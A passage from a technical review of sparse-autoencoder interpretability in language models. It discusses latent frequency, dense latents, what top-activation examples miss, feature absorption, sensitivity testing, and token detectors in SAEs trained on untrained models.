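Σ *f*ᵢ (1 + *f*ᵢ/*f*₀)

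where *f*₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term begins to dominate. With *f*₀ at 10%, the even pair costs 0.150 and the uneven pair 0.198. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents, with a modest loss in reconstruction. Some frequent latents survived, and among these there were interpretable ones at every level of sparsity.

Smith and colleagues aren't sure that this is an improvement. The latents that disappeared may have carried a meaning nobody had worked out. The penalty may also have split one obscure, frequent latent into several rarer, equally obscure ones. If so, all latents in such an SAE would look rare, and frequency would no longer help identify the obscure ones.

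Their other proposal concerns how to average scores over an SAE. Someone who opens a text and looks at the active latents will mostly meet the frequent ones, so Smith and colleagues weight each latent's score *s*ᵢ by its frequency:

weighted score = Σ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *f*ᵢ

They support this with an extreme case in which most latents each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, and the few others encode everything else. Suppose there are 98,000 pair detectors with a score of 1 and 2,000 other latents with a score of 0, and 1,000 of those 2,000 are active on any given token. The plain average is 0.98. But at most one pair detector is active on a token, along with 1,000 latents that score 0, so the weighted average is no more than 0.001.

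In Smith and colleagues' comparison of SAE designs, plain averages showed no clear pattern, but weighted scores fell for nearly all designs as more latents were active per token. SAEs with the quadratic penalty became more interpretable again beyond a certain point, and Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this reversal.

Nearly all of the weight in the weighted score can fall on a few latents, which is a weakness in practice. If A and B score 1 and C scores 0, the plain average is 0.67 and the weighted average is 0.99, almost entirely because of B. Similarly, in a random sample of a few hundred latents, a handful of frequent ones would determine the result. Drawing latents in proportion to their frequency and taking a plain average estimates the same quantity with less noise.

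The tests may cause some of the low scores of frequent latents. Detection needs passages on which the latent does not fire, and Zhang and Wang point out that these become impossible to find for a latent that is nearly always active. The problem starts at much lower densities. If firings were independent, a latent with a density of 10% would not fire on only 3.4% of 32-token passages, and one with a density of 30% on about one passage in 90,000. Clustering makes passages without firings more common, but they are then likely to be unusual texts, such as lists or code, so the judge takes a different test from the one it takes for rare latents.

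### Dense latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that latents firing on a large share of tokens are not accidents of training, although many researchers suspected they were. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and they took the densities for Gemma Scope from Neuronpedia.

Researchers tested whether dense latents, which fire on many tokens, come from the model's activations or from SAE training. They removed from the activations of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25 the directions that the dense latents represent, then trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. Both results held for two sizes of SAE. So the density comes from something present in the model's activations at many tokens,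 not from the training procedure. The experiment can't show whether what the dense latents pick up has a meaning.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction along which the model's activation can go either way. Sun and colleagues measure this with the score

*s*ᵢ = max over *j* of cos(encoder *i*, encoder *j*) · cos(decoder *i*, decoder *j*)

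which is 1 for two latents that point in exactly opposite directions, since both cosines are then −1. Most latents with a frequency above 30% scored more than 0.9. A signal that is present at every token, half the time positive and half the time negative, would appear in the records as two latents with a density of 50% each. The strongest examples of either one would show only one end of the scale.

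Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current subject, which differs from text to text | Steering toward one latent of a pair brings up its subject in that text |
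| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of them changes how uncertain the model is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | These word classes predict firing with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

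The six classes together account for less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse properties. At layer 25, 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents, which implies only about 105 in total. Since each dense latent fires on more than a tenth of all tokens, an average of at least ten are active per token.

The context-binding latents are especially hard to interpret from examples. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which side the output matched. The language model couldn't decide in 2 to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, compared with 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts.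 Ten strong examples from ten different texts would seem to be about ten unrelated subjects, so a careful reader would call the latent polysemantic.

These findings are compatible with the low scores Smith and colleagues measured. An alphabet latent for "r" has a clear role, but that role concerns the next token, and the tokens the latent fires on may have nothing in common, so a description of the activating text would miss it. Ignoring dense latents when reading stored records therefore loses little, but deleting them from the SAE may remove something the model uses. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped develop the quadratic penalty, also co-wrote the paper on dense latents, which presents its results as a challenge to such penalties.

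The alphabet class also illustrates how little a latent's frequency has to do with its kind of meaning. The latent for "r" has a density of 16%, whereas a more specific latent for tokens that start with "br" has a density of 0.6%.

### Evidence that points the other way

The clearest result against the argument comes from CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's summary of each picture, using 30,000 latents with 64 active at a time. They measured interpretability as clarity, which is how similar the 20 pictures that most activate a latent look. In all four CLIP models they tested, latents that fired more often tended to have higher clarity, though this correlation was weaker than the one between clarity and the strength of the top five activations. They note that the positive correlation contradicts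 the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability.

Judging each latent's clarity from its top 20 pictures could by itself produce a correlation between clarity and how often a latent fires. The test set has 50,000 pictures, and 64 of 30,000 latents are active per picture, so the average latent fires on about 107 pictures. For a latent that fires on only 25, the top 20 make up 80% of its activations, including weak ones. For one that fires on 2,000, they are the strongest 1%. Weak activations are usually harder to interpret, so the rare latent looks less clear even if the two are equally clear at the same relative strength.

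Text records have the same bias, because ten examples cover a much larger share of a rare latent's firings than of a frequent one's. The size of the correlation also wouldn't carry over to language models, because frequency here means the share of pictures, not of tokens.

Zhang and Wang provide evidence from language models, though they mainly study a related quantity they call dominance. A latent's dominance is its share of the summed activations of all latents on each token, averaged over all tokens. A latent can be dominant because it fires often, because it fires strongly, or both. They rank the latents of each SAE by dominance and compare the top quarter with the rest.

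One method scores a latent by showing a language model its explanation and three passages with low, medium and high activation, then counting how often the model puts all three in the right order. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The passages cover the latent's own range of activation, so a shortage of passages where the latent doesn't fire isn't a problem for very frequent latents. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap was about five points or more for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but there was no significant difference for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

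Dominant latents also fire more often, so frequency might explain the gap. Zhang and Wang tested this by pairing dominant latents with less dominant ones from the same SAE whose frequency rank was within ten percentile points. They could match 70% of the dominant latents. The gap in this analysis was 1.6 points without matching and 2.1 with matching (95% interval 1.1 to 3.1). If frequency were the cause, matching should have shrunk the gap. The slight increase hints that frequency itself may do no harm, but the two estimates are too close to say more.

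The evidence for this result is weaker in larger models. If dominance made no difference, the dominant quarter would do worse in about half of cases. It did worse in 42%, 50% and 42% of cases among the SAEs for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, respectively, and in 75% for Gemma-2-9B.

The evidence supports treating a high firing frequency as a warning sign, but not using frequency to rank all latents. Smith and colleagues found a trend across the whole range, but only in one layer of one model, and their score reflects only the text on which a latent fires. A frequency cut-off near 10% would remove mostly latents that are hard to explain from examples. It would also remove few of the latents to be read, since dense latents make up less than 1% of the latents in the SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B.

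### How frequency and token entropy are linked

Frequency and corpus entropy rise together for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. At the low end, the cap that the number of firings puts on entropy keeps the values for rare latents down, as described earlier. At the other end, a very frequent latent can't have a low entropy, because no single token is common enough to account for all of its firings. If the most common token makes up a share *p*_max of the corpus, the largest possible share of the latent's firings on one token is *p*_max/*f*, and so

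*H* ≥ log₂(*f* / *p*_max)

whenever *f* exceeds *p*_max. Suppose the comma is the most common token, at 5%. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens gets at most a quarter of its firings from commas, and its entropy is at least 2 bits. One that fires on every token has the entropy of the corpus itself.

Peak entropy can move in the opposite direction. Suppose the earlier latent for colors, which is slightly stronger on "red" than on the rest, covers six equally common colors. If it fires 12 times in the sample, twice per color, its ten strongest examples include only two cases of "red", and the peak entropy is between 2.3 and 2.5 bits. If it fires 1,200 times, all ten are "red" and the entropy is 0. The latent has the same meaning in both cases, but it looks like a single-token latent when it fires more often.

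Low entropy in interpretable latents may therefore show only that they fire rarely. The earlier remedy of drawing 50 firings from every latent equalizes the upper limit on corpus entropy. In a sample of 3.1 million tokens, it excludes latents with a density below about 0.0016%, because they fire fewer than 50 times. It also leaves the lower limit in place, so dense latents will still look varied.

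Matching latents by frequency addresses both limits. Following Zhang and Wang's procedure, one would pair each low-entropy latent with a high-entropy latent of similar frequency from the same SAE, then compare their interpretability scores. However, many latents have no close match. When Zhang and Wang tightened their matching tolerance from ten percentile points to five, the share of dominant latents they could match fell from 70% to 55%. The densest latents will be the hardest to pair because very few of them can have low entropy.

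A partial correlation keeps all the latents. With *x* for entropy, *y* for the interpretability score and *z* for the logarithm of frequency, it is

*r*ₓᵧ given *z* = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ_z *r*ᵧ_z) / √((1 − *r*ₓ_z²)(1 − *r*ᵧ_z²))

Suppose entropy has a correlation of −0.3 with the score and 0.6 with log frequency, and log frequency has a correlation of −0.4 with the score. The partial correlation between entropy and the score is then only −0.08, so frequency would account for most of their apparent relationship. The formula assumes linear relationships, but the limits on entropy make that doubtful at both ends. It also treats the measured frequency as exact. For rare latents, clustering alone can make that measurement wrong by a fifth or more, so some of the influence of frequency will remain after the correction.

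## What the strongest examples leave out

Software selects a latent's published examples by running the model over a corpus, ranking the places where the latent fires by activation strength, and keeping the highest. The examples therefore show what activates the latent most strongly, even if that accounts for few of its firings.

Another invented latent, E, illustrates how misleading this can be. E responds to medical text and fires 2,000 times in a sample of 3,145,728 tokens, a density of 0.064%. The word "doctor" accounts for 200 of these firings, with values between 8 and 10. The other 1,800 fall evenly on 36 words such as "nurse", "fever" and "dosage", with values between 1 and 6 and an average of 3. All of the top 20 examples peak on "doctor", so E has a lexical purity of 1 and a peak entropy of 0, just like a single-token latent. But over all firings, "doctor" has a share of 0.1 and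 each of the other words a share of 0.025, so the entropy is

*H* = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 36 · 0.025 · log₂ 0.025 = 5.12 bits

| Firings of latent E | Distinct tokens | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strongest 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 drawn at random, on average | 15 | 3.8 | 14 |
| All 2,000, weighted by activation (mean of 9 for "doctor") | 37 | 4.69 | 26 |
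| All 2,000, counted equally | 37 | 5.12 | 35 |

Making the list ten times longer wouldn't help, but a random sample of just three firings would include at least one on a word other than "doctor" 99.9% of the time. The windows around the top peaks may show a little more, because "nurse" sometimes appears near "doctor", but they would miss words that rarely appear near it.

E has a clear meaning, but it is broader than its list suggests. Another latent could have the same 20 examples and fire weakly on 36 unrelated words. Its entropy would match E's in every row, so a reader would have to look at the weaker examples to tell the two apart.

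### Ratings by activation level

Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning from their top examples alone, so Bricken and colleagues sampled weaker activations too for their 2023 ratings. They divided the activation range of each unit (latent or neuron), from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Co-author Adam Jermyn then rated the samples blind on a scale up to 14. The median rating was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. Examples from stronger intervals fit the overall interpretation better than those from weaker ones. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 units, only two or three per unit.

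A latent that responds to Arabic script shows the same trend, and no rater is needed to measure it because the characters identify the script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the latent is barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training text, so the weak firings aren't random, though three in four of them are on something other than Arabic.

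*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found a similar decline in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents fit that latent's proposed meaning. The strongest activations all fit very well, and the weaker ones fit less well. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. One for transit infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which hole to pass a mechanical part through. These weak activations broaden the meaning more than they contradict it, but the researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret.

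In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of random activations, especially for GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. They also tested explanations written as short token patterns with wildcards. To build a pattern, a program takes up to 16 randomly chosen activating passages and finds the shortest ending of each that still produces at least half the original activation. Recall is the share of other random activations that the pattern matches, and precision is the share of the pattern's matches on which the latent activates.

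For one latent, whose examples include "pranks" and "Prankster", 97% of the pattern's matches were correct (precision 0.97), but it missed 44% of the firings (recall 0.56). For another, whose examples are mostly dates and strings of digits, precision and recall were both about 0.05. TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity, with only slightly lower precision, probably because TopK removes many weak and spurious activations.

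These three studies are fairly old for the field, but newer work suggests that the problem remains. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observed that many latents are interpretable only when strongly active, so they trained SAEs whose activations can only be 0 or 1, which rules out weak activations. The latents became more interpretable, but reconstruction got worse and more latents fired extremely often without a clear meaning. After they adjusted the interpretability scores for frequency, ordinary SAEs scored slightly better than binary ones. Removing weak activations may therefore have moved some of the hard-to-interpret activity into other latents.

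There is good reason to ignore the faintest activations. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and that setting very small ones to zero can make a latent more specific with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. The case for ignoring weak activations is less convincing for a latent like E, where words other than "doctor" make up 75% of the total activation. Each of those firings contributes little, but there are nine times as many of them as firings on "doctor".

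The level of activation can also carry meaning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full account of a unit must explain how strongly it fires, or show that the strength doesn't matter. It describes a unit that takes one value outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list. If the third value is the highest, the top examples will all show nested lists, and a reader won't learn that the unit tracks depth.

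### The corpus behind the examples

The strongest examples depend on which text was searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, across several corpora. A neuron could show one clear pattern in one corpus and a different, equally clear pattern in another. They attribute this partly to each corpus covering only a narrow range of possible sentences.

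In a collection of pharmacy leaflets that never mention doctors, E's top 20 examples might likewise all peak on "dosage". Purity would be 1 and peak entropy 0 in both corpora, but a reader would name a different word for each. The choice of corpus can therefore change what a latent appears to mean as well as how often it fires.

Nobody seems to have repeated the BERT comparison directly on SAE latents, by collecting top examples for the same latents from two corpora and asking readers what each latent means, but two individual cases are relevant. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and doesn't fire on French. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The top examples from an English corpus could look equally consistent for both latents,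 although one seems to respond to an English phrase and the other to the bridge itself.

### When a latent fails to fire

Activating examples show what text is like when a latent fires, but not how often the latent fires on text of that kind, which researchers call its sensitivity. A latent whose ten strongest examples are all court reports may still fail to fire on nine out of ten court reports.

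One cause of such gaps is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes it for properties that form a hierarchy. For example, every token "short" also starts with S. Suppose the model represents these two properties by perpendicular directions **s** and **w**, each of length 1, so that its activation at "short" is **s** + **w**. An SAE with one latent for each property must activate both at this token, and their activations add up to 2. A single latent with the direction (**s** + **w**)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so training that rewards sparsity will favor it. The latent for "short" then absorbs the S direction, and the latent for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short".

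In a small simulation with four known properties, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second property could occur only with the first, the latent for the first property stopped firing whenever the second was present.

They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on " short"; latent 1085, which responds to spellings of "short", fires instead. On a spelling task, switching off latent 1085 affected the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction.

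Both records would mislead a reader who relied on them. Latent 1085 would look like a single-token latent, although it also passes first-letter information to the rest of the model. Latent 6510's examples would include so many different words starting with S that the missing one wouldn't stand out. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, those with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents that were precise but missed many words, and those with many active latents tended to have the opposite problem.

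Testing sensitivity for thousands of latents requires new text that resembles the known examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating snippets per latent, 10 of them the strongest and 5 sampled with a preference for strong activations. They didn't include a description of the latent, because descriptions had made the new texts less likely to activate it. The model wrote ten similar texts for each latent, and the sensitivity score is the share that activated the latent.

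The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most five of the ten new texts, and 23 on at most two. Chance explains few of these cases. If the texts are independent, a latent that fires on 90% of such texts in general has about a 1 in 600 chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten.

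The low scores could also mean that the generated texts were bad. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated.

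This is good evidence that the texts fit what a person sees in the examples, but it doesn't rule out that the latent responds to a narrower property that people overlook. That may not matter much in practice, because a label based on the examples would predict the latent's behavior badly either way.

Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24) and hardly at all with firing frequency (−0.06), so neither helps much in finding latents that often fail to fire when they should. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. Absorption could explain this trend, because a wider SAE has more latents for specific concepts, and these can fire in place of general ones.

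The trend comes from a selected group of latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or often failed to fire on their own shortened snippets. These exclusions removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. If the excluded latents are also less reliable on new text, the true decline with width is steeper than the measured one.

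Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents active on a text stayed active on paraphrases of it. For the latents they call rare, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed per token rose from 32 to 128. Quadrupling the width made almost no difference. These results differ from those of Tian and colleagues, who had found that width reduces sensitivity and that more active latents increase it.

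The two studies may disagree because they test activations of different strengths. Tian and colleagues' texts imitate mostly strong examples, whereas a paraphrase test also includes latents that barely made the top *k*. In Huang and colleagues' data, a paraphrase turned off 94% of the latents closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of those farthest above it. Raising *k* probably adds many latents that are barely active. The studies also use autoencoders of different widths, from 3,072 to 12,288 latents in one and from 65,000 to a million in the other.

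We can infer little from either result about a latent like A, which responds to the word "river". The latents that Huang and colleagues call "rare" fire at a rate of 0.5% to 5%, more often than even B. A paraphrase might also replace "river" with "stream", and A should not fire on that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents track wording. Low sensitivity to paraphrases is therefore a poor reason to call a narrow latent unreliable.

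### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to add random activating examples. The program that searches a corpus for each latent's strongest activations can also keep a random sample in the same pass, with little extra compute. When EleutherAI tested this on GPT-2 latents, explanations written from the whole range of activations scored better than those written from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples.

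Random examples mostly come from the lower part of the range, so a sample of 20 may contain few strong ones. Sampling equally from each activation level avoids this, but the result depends on how the levels are defined. If each level holds a tenth of E's firings, "doctor" fills the top level and is absent from the other nine. With 11 intervals of equal width, as in Bricken and colleagues' study, it fills three of the nine intervals that contain any firings. "Doctor" therefore makes up a tenth of the first sample and a third of the second. Tenths represent the typical firing better, while equal-width intervals show more clearly how the meaning changes with strength. Both methods require reading more examples. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating examples per latent, five from each tenth.

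More activating examples can't correct a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" got a high score because the word is there every time the unit fires, and random text rarely contains "stop" in other phrases. Finding the mistake requires near-miss negatives, which are texts that fit the label but should not activate the latent if its meaning is narrower.

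One source of near misses is text that activates a latent with a similar decoder direction. EleutherAI tried this, but its method didn't fully account for latents that fire on the same text, so some of its negative examples may actually activate the latent being tested. Researchers can also write the texts themselves. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on misspelled variable names in code. When they tested it on other texts, it didn't fire on typos in English prose, but it did fire on other programming errors, such as division by zero. The label "typos" would therefore have wrongly included typos in prose and excluded other programming errors.

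*SAEExplainer* (2026) turns this kind of test into a number. A language model uses the explanation to write some texts that should activate the latent and some that should not, and the score is

Δ*A* = *A*_high − *A*_low

where each *A* is the average, over one set of texts, of the highest activation in each text. The difference depends on the latent's scale, so a latent with activations around 50 can easily beat a better-explained one with activations around 5. Dividing by *A*_high would make latents easier to compare, as long as *A*_high isn't close to zero.

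| Remedy | Error it can reveal | Extra cost | Possible from the strongest examples alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating examples | The typical firing differs from the strongest | Almost none during the original search; otherwise a new pass over a corpus | No |
| Sampling by level | The meaning changes with strength | As above, plus more reading | No |
| Near-miss negatives | The label is too broad | New texts for each latent, and a model run | No |
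| New texts similar to the examples | The latent often stays silent | New texts for each latent, and a model run | No |
| A second corpus | The pattern is specific to one corpus | Another pass for the whole SAE | No |

One pass over a corpus can be used for every latent in an SAE, but new texts have to be written for each latent separately. Testing 16,384 latents on ten texts of 21 tokens each would take 3.4 million tokens, about as many as Neuronpedia's sample for Llama Scope. Having a language model write more than 160,000 texts would cost more than running the SAE's underlying model on them.

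Stored records do allow two partial checks. If a file includes weaker examples, its lowest peak value will show how far down the range it goes. For a latent whose examples all peak on one word, the density gives a lower limit on how often it fires on anything else:

share of firings on other tokens ≥ 1 − *p*ᵥ / *f*

Here *f* is the latent's density, and *p*ᵥ is the word's share of all tokens in the same corpus, including spelling variants. If "doctor" occurs 220 times in the sample, at least 89% of E's 2,000 firings must be on other words, even though none of those words appears at a peak. For latent D, which has A's examples but also fires on closing brackets, the lower bound is 99.9%. The check needs only a word count of the corpus, but it can't reveal other firings when a latent fires less often than its word occurs. A latent that fires on some uses of "the" and on many other words could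 therefore still pass.

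## Whether few trigger tokens mean a learned concept

A latent that fires on a single word should get a good explanation score. The explainer only has to name the word, and a judge who knows the word can predict where the latent fires. Whether narrowness marks a good latent depends on whether "good" means that people can easily describe when the latent fires or that the latent shows something the model learned in training.

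Latent A responds to "river", which makes it easy to describe, but its ten strongest examples don't show that the model has learned anything about rivers. A language model has a vector for every token even before training, when those vectors are random. An SAE trained on an untrained model could devote a latent to the vector for "river", and that latent's ten strongest examples could look exactly like A's.

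### Why SAEs form token detectors

The single-token runs described earlier correctly predicted the top token for about 30% of all latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Context can't have mattered much for most of these latents. Some may respond to position instead, because a token fed in alone is always at the start of the text.

*Tokenized SAEs* traces such latents to two causes. One is that a model's activation at a token resembles the activation the same token would have without any context. The paper's longer online version compares the activation at the end of each of about 38,000 prompts, all 128 tokens long, with the activations of single tokens without context. In every model and layer, the closest match was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time. With vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, this would almost never happen by chance.

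The other cause is that some short phrases are far more common than others, by a factor of more than a million in the web corpus OpenWebText. SAE training minimizes the average squared error, so removing a little error at a very common token can lower the average more than removing a lot at a rare pattern. Suppose a token makes up 0.1% of a billion training tokens, and a latent for it lowers the squared error by 1 each time, for a total reduction of a million. A latent for a pattern that occurs 1,000 times would have to lower the error by 1,000 each time to achieve the same reduction.

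As this account predicts, the SAEs in the study reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active latents.

Ma and colleagues describe a mechanism that doesn't depend on how common a token is. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as a cue, such as the word "wait", plus everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**

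The cue always has the direction **v**₁, while **g** is a random vector spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. A sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 in magnitude and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. With *a* = *b* = 1, 100 other directions and λ = 0.6, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7. The other coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 99.7% of them are below 0.3 in magnitude and become zero, which leaves a code that contains the cue and almost nothing else about the reasoning.

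Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but their model assumes that pieces of reasoning share no direction except the cue. If they shared another direction, a latent could represent it as easily as it represents "wait".

If token detectors take up latents only because the token is such a large part of the activation, an SAE that gets the token for free should need fewer of them. *Tokenized SAEs* adds a table with one vector **w**(*t*) for each vocabulary item *t*, so the reconstruction becomes

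**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec + **w**(*t*)

In the SAEs trained this way, fewer than 5% of latents fired strongly on any single token. In a blind comparison, the researchers also rated 20 latents from each SAE on a scale of 1 to 5 for consistency, which measures how well the examples fit one pattern, and complexity, which ranges from single tokens to deep semantics.

| SAE for GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Consistency | Complexity |
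|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU with token table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with token table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

With the token table, consistency fell slightly in one pair and rose in the other. It should have fallen a lot if narrowness were what made latents consistent. These results don't support the idea that latents have to be narrow to be clear, but the evidence is weak, as the paper cautions, because there were 20 latents per SAE.

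### Latents from untrained models

Text is uneven and tokens have vectors whether or not a model is trained, so SAEs for untrained models should also contain token detectors with good explanation scores. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomized versions and a noise control.

| Version | Weights | Token vectors |
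|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Fully re-randomized | As above | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

They trained TopK SAEs on several or all layers of each version, with 32 active latents per token. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing.

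In many settings, the randomized models scored about as well as the trained ones. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and randomized results overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that explanation scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

The control helps rule out the possibility that the judge relied on the placement or number of marks, the shortcut that Chen found in fuzzing items. If the judge had done so, the control would presumably have scored well too. Unlike the control, the randomized models have a fixed vector for each token, so the explanations probably describe those vectors.

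Heap and colleagues also found this similarity with detection scores, and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text for the models they rechecked. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions and four latents active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the normal SAEs but had similar explanation scores. The average explanation score therefore seems insensitive to quite large differences in what an SAE captures.

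Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. The SAEs also grew with the models, from 32,768 latents to 262,144, and Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific as SAEs get larger. But varying the SAE size between 12,288 and 98,304 latents on Pythia-160M changed little, so SAE size probably doesn't fully explain the rise.

Their examples include two latents from untrained versions of Pythia-6.9B. One, from the step-0 version, fires on "trainers", and its three top examples are about tennis coaches, training simulators and Asics shoes. Its explanation begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others", which sounds like a concept but fits only the first example. The other, from the fully re-randomized version, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its explanation refers to nouns for individuals or entities with authority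 over something.

By comparison, a latent at layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development", and all three of its top examples contain the phrase "Economic Development". Judged by peak tokens alone, this latent is about as narrow as the other two. But the text around "Development" stays on one subject across the examples, unlike the text around "trainers" and "Stark". Three examples per latent are too few for a general rule, and a trained model can also have latents that ignore context. Still, a narrow latent whose contexts vary widely is what one would expect from an untrained model.

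It may seem odd that a random network keeps tokens apart through many layers. Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose the inputs are sparse mixtures of certain directions, **x** = D**z**, with few nonzero entries in **z**. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z**

This is still a sparse mixture with the same coefficients but in new directions, so the directions for an SAE to learn are the columns of WD instead of those of D. A real transformer is more than a single matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random two-layer network with ReLU preserves much of this structure. Passing word vectors through such a network even made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open whether the random models mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

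### High entropy from abstraction and from noise

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, so they also measured window entropy, which requires only the strongest examples.

In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so typical latents in later layers depended less on a single token. In the randomized models, entropy was generally lower and didn't show the same rise. The noise control had high entropy at every layer.

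Entropy distinguishes trained from randomized models where explanation scores often can't, but narrow latents are more typical of the randomized models, which is the opposite of what the narrowness argument would suggest. For example, if 90% of latents in a randomized model are narrow and 60% in a trained one, a narrow latent drawn from one of the two at random is 1.5 times as likely to come from the randomized model.

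Heap and colleagues also plot entropy against the fuzzing score for single latents of Pythia-6.9B:

| Version | Entropy | Relation to the fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Low to high | Weaker negative correlation; some latents have high entropy and a high score |
| Randomized | Mostly low | Negative correlation |
| Noise control | High | No visible correlation; scores are low |

They describe these patterns without giving correlation coefficients. Even so, the plots are a problem for anyone who wants to validate narrowness as a proxy, because narrowness and explanation scores are more clearly related in the models that have learned nothing. A study could therefore report an encouraging correlation that would have been at least as strong without any training.

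High entropy can come from noise as well as from abstraction, but combining it with a score separates the two. Latents with high entropy and a high score appeared only in the trained model, so they are better candidates for something learned than latents with low entropy and a high score, which appeared in both kinds of model.

Calculating a score takes far more compute than calculating an entropy, and this approach would also miss learned latents that explainers find hard to describe. All the evidence comes from one family of models and one text corpus. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores don't reveal whether SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones.

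### Latents that reappear in another SAE

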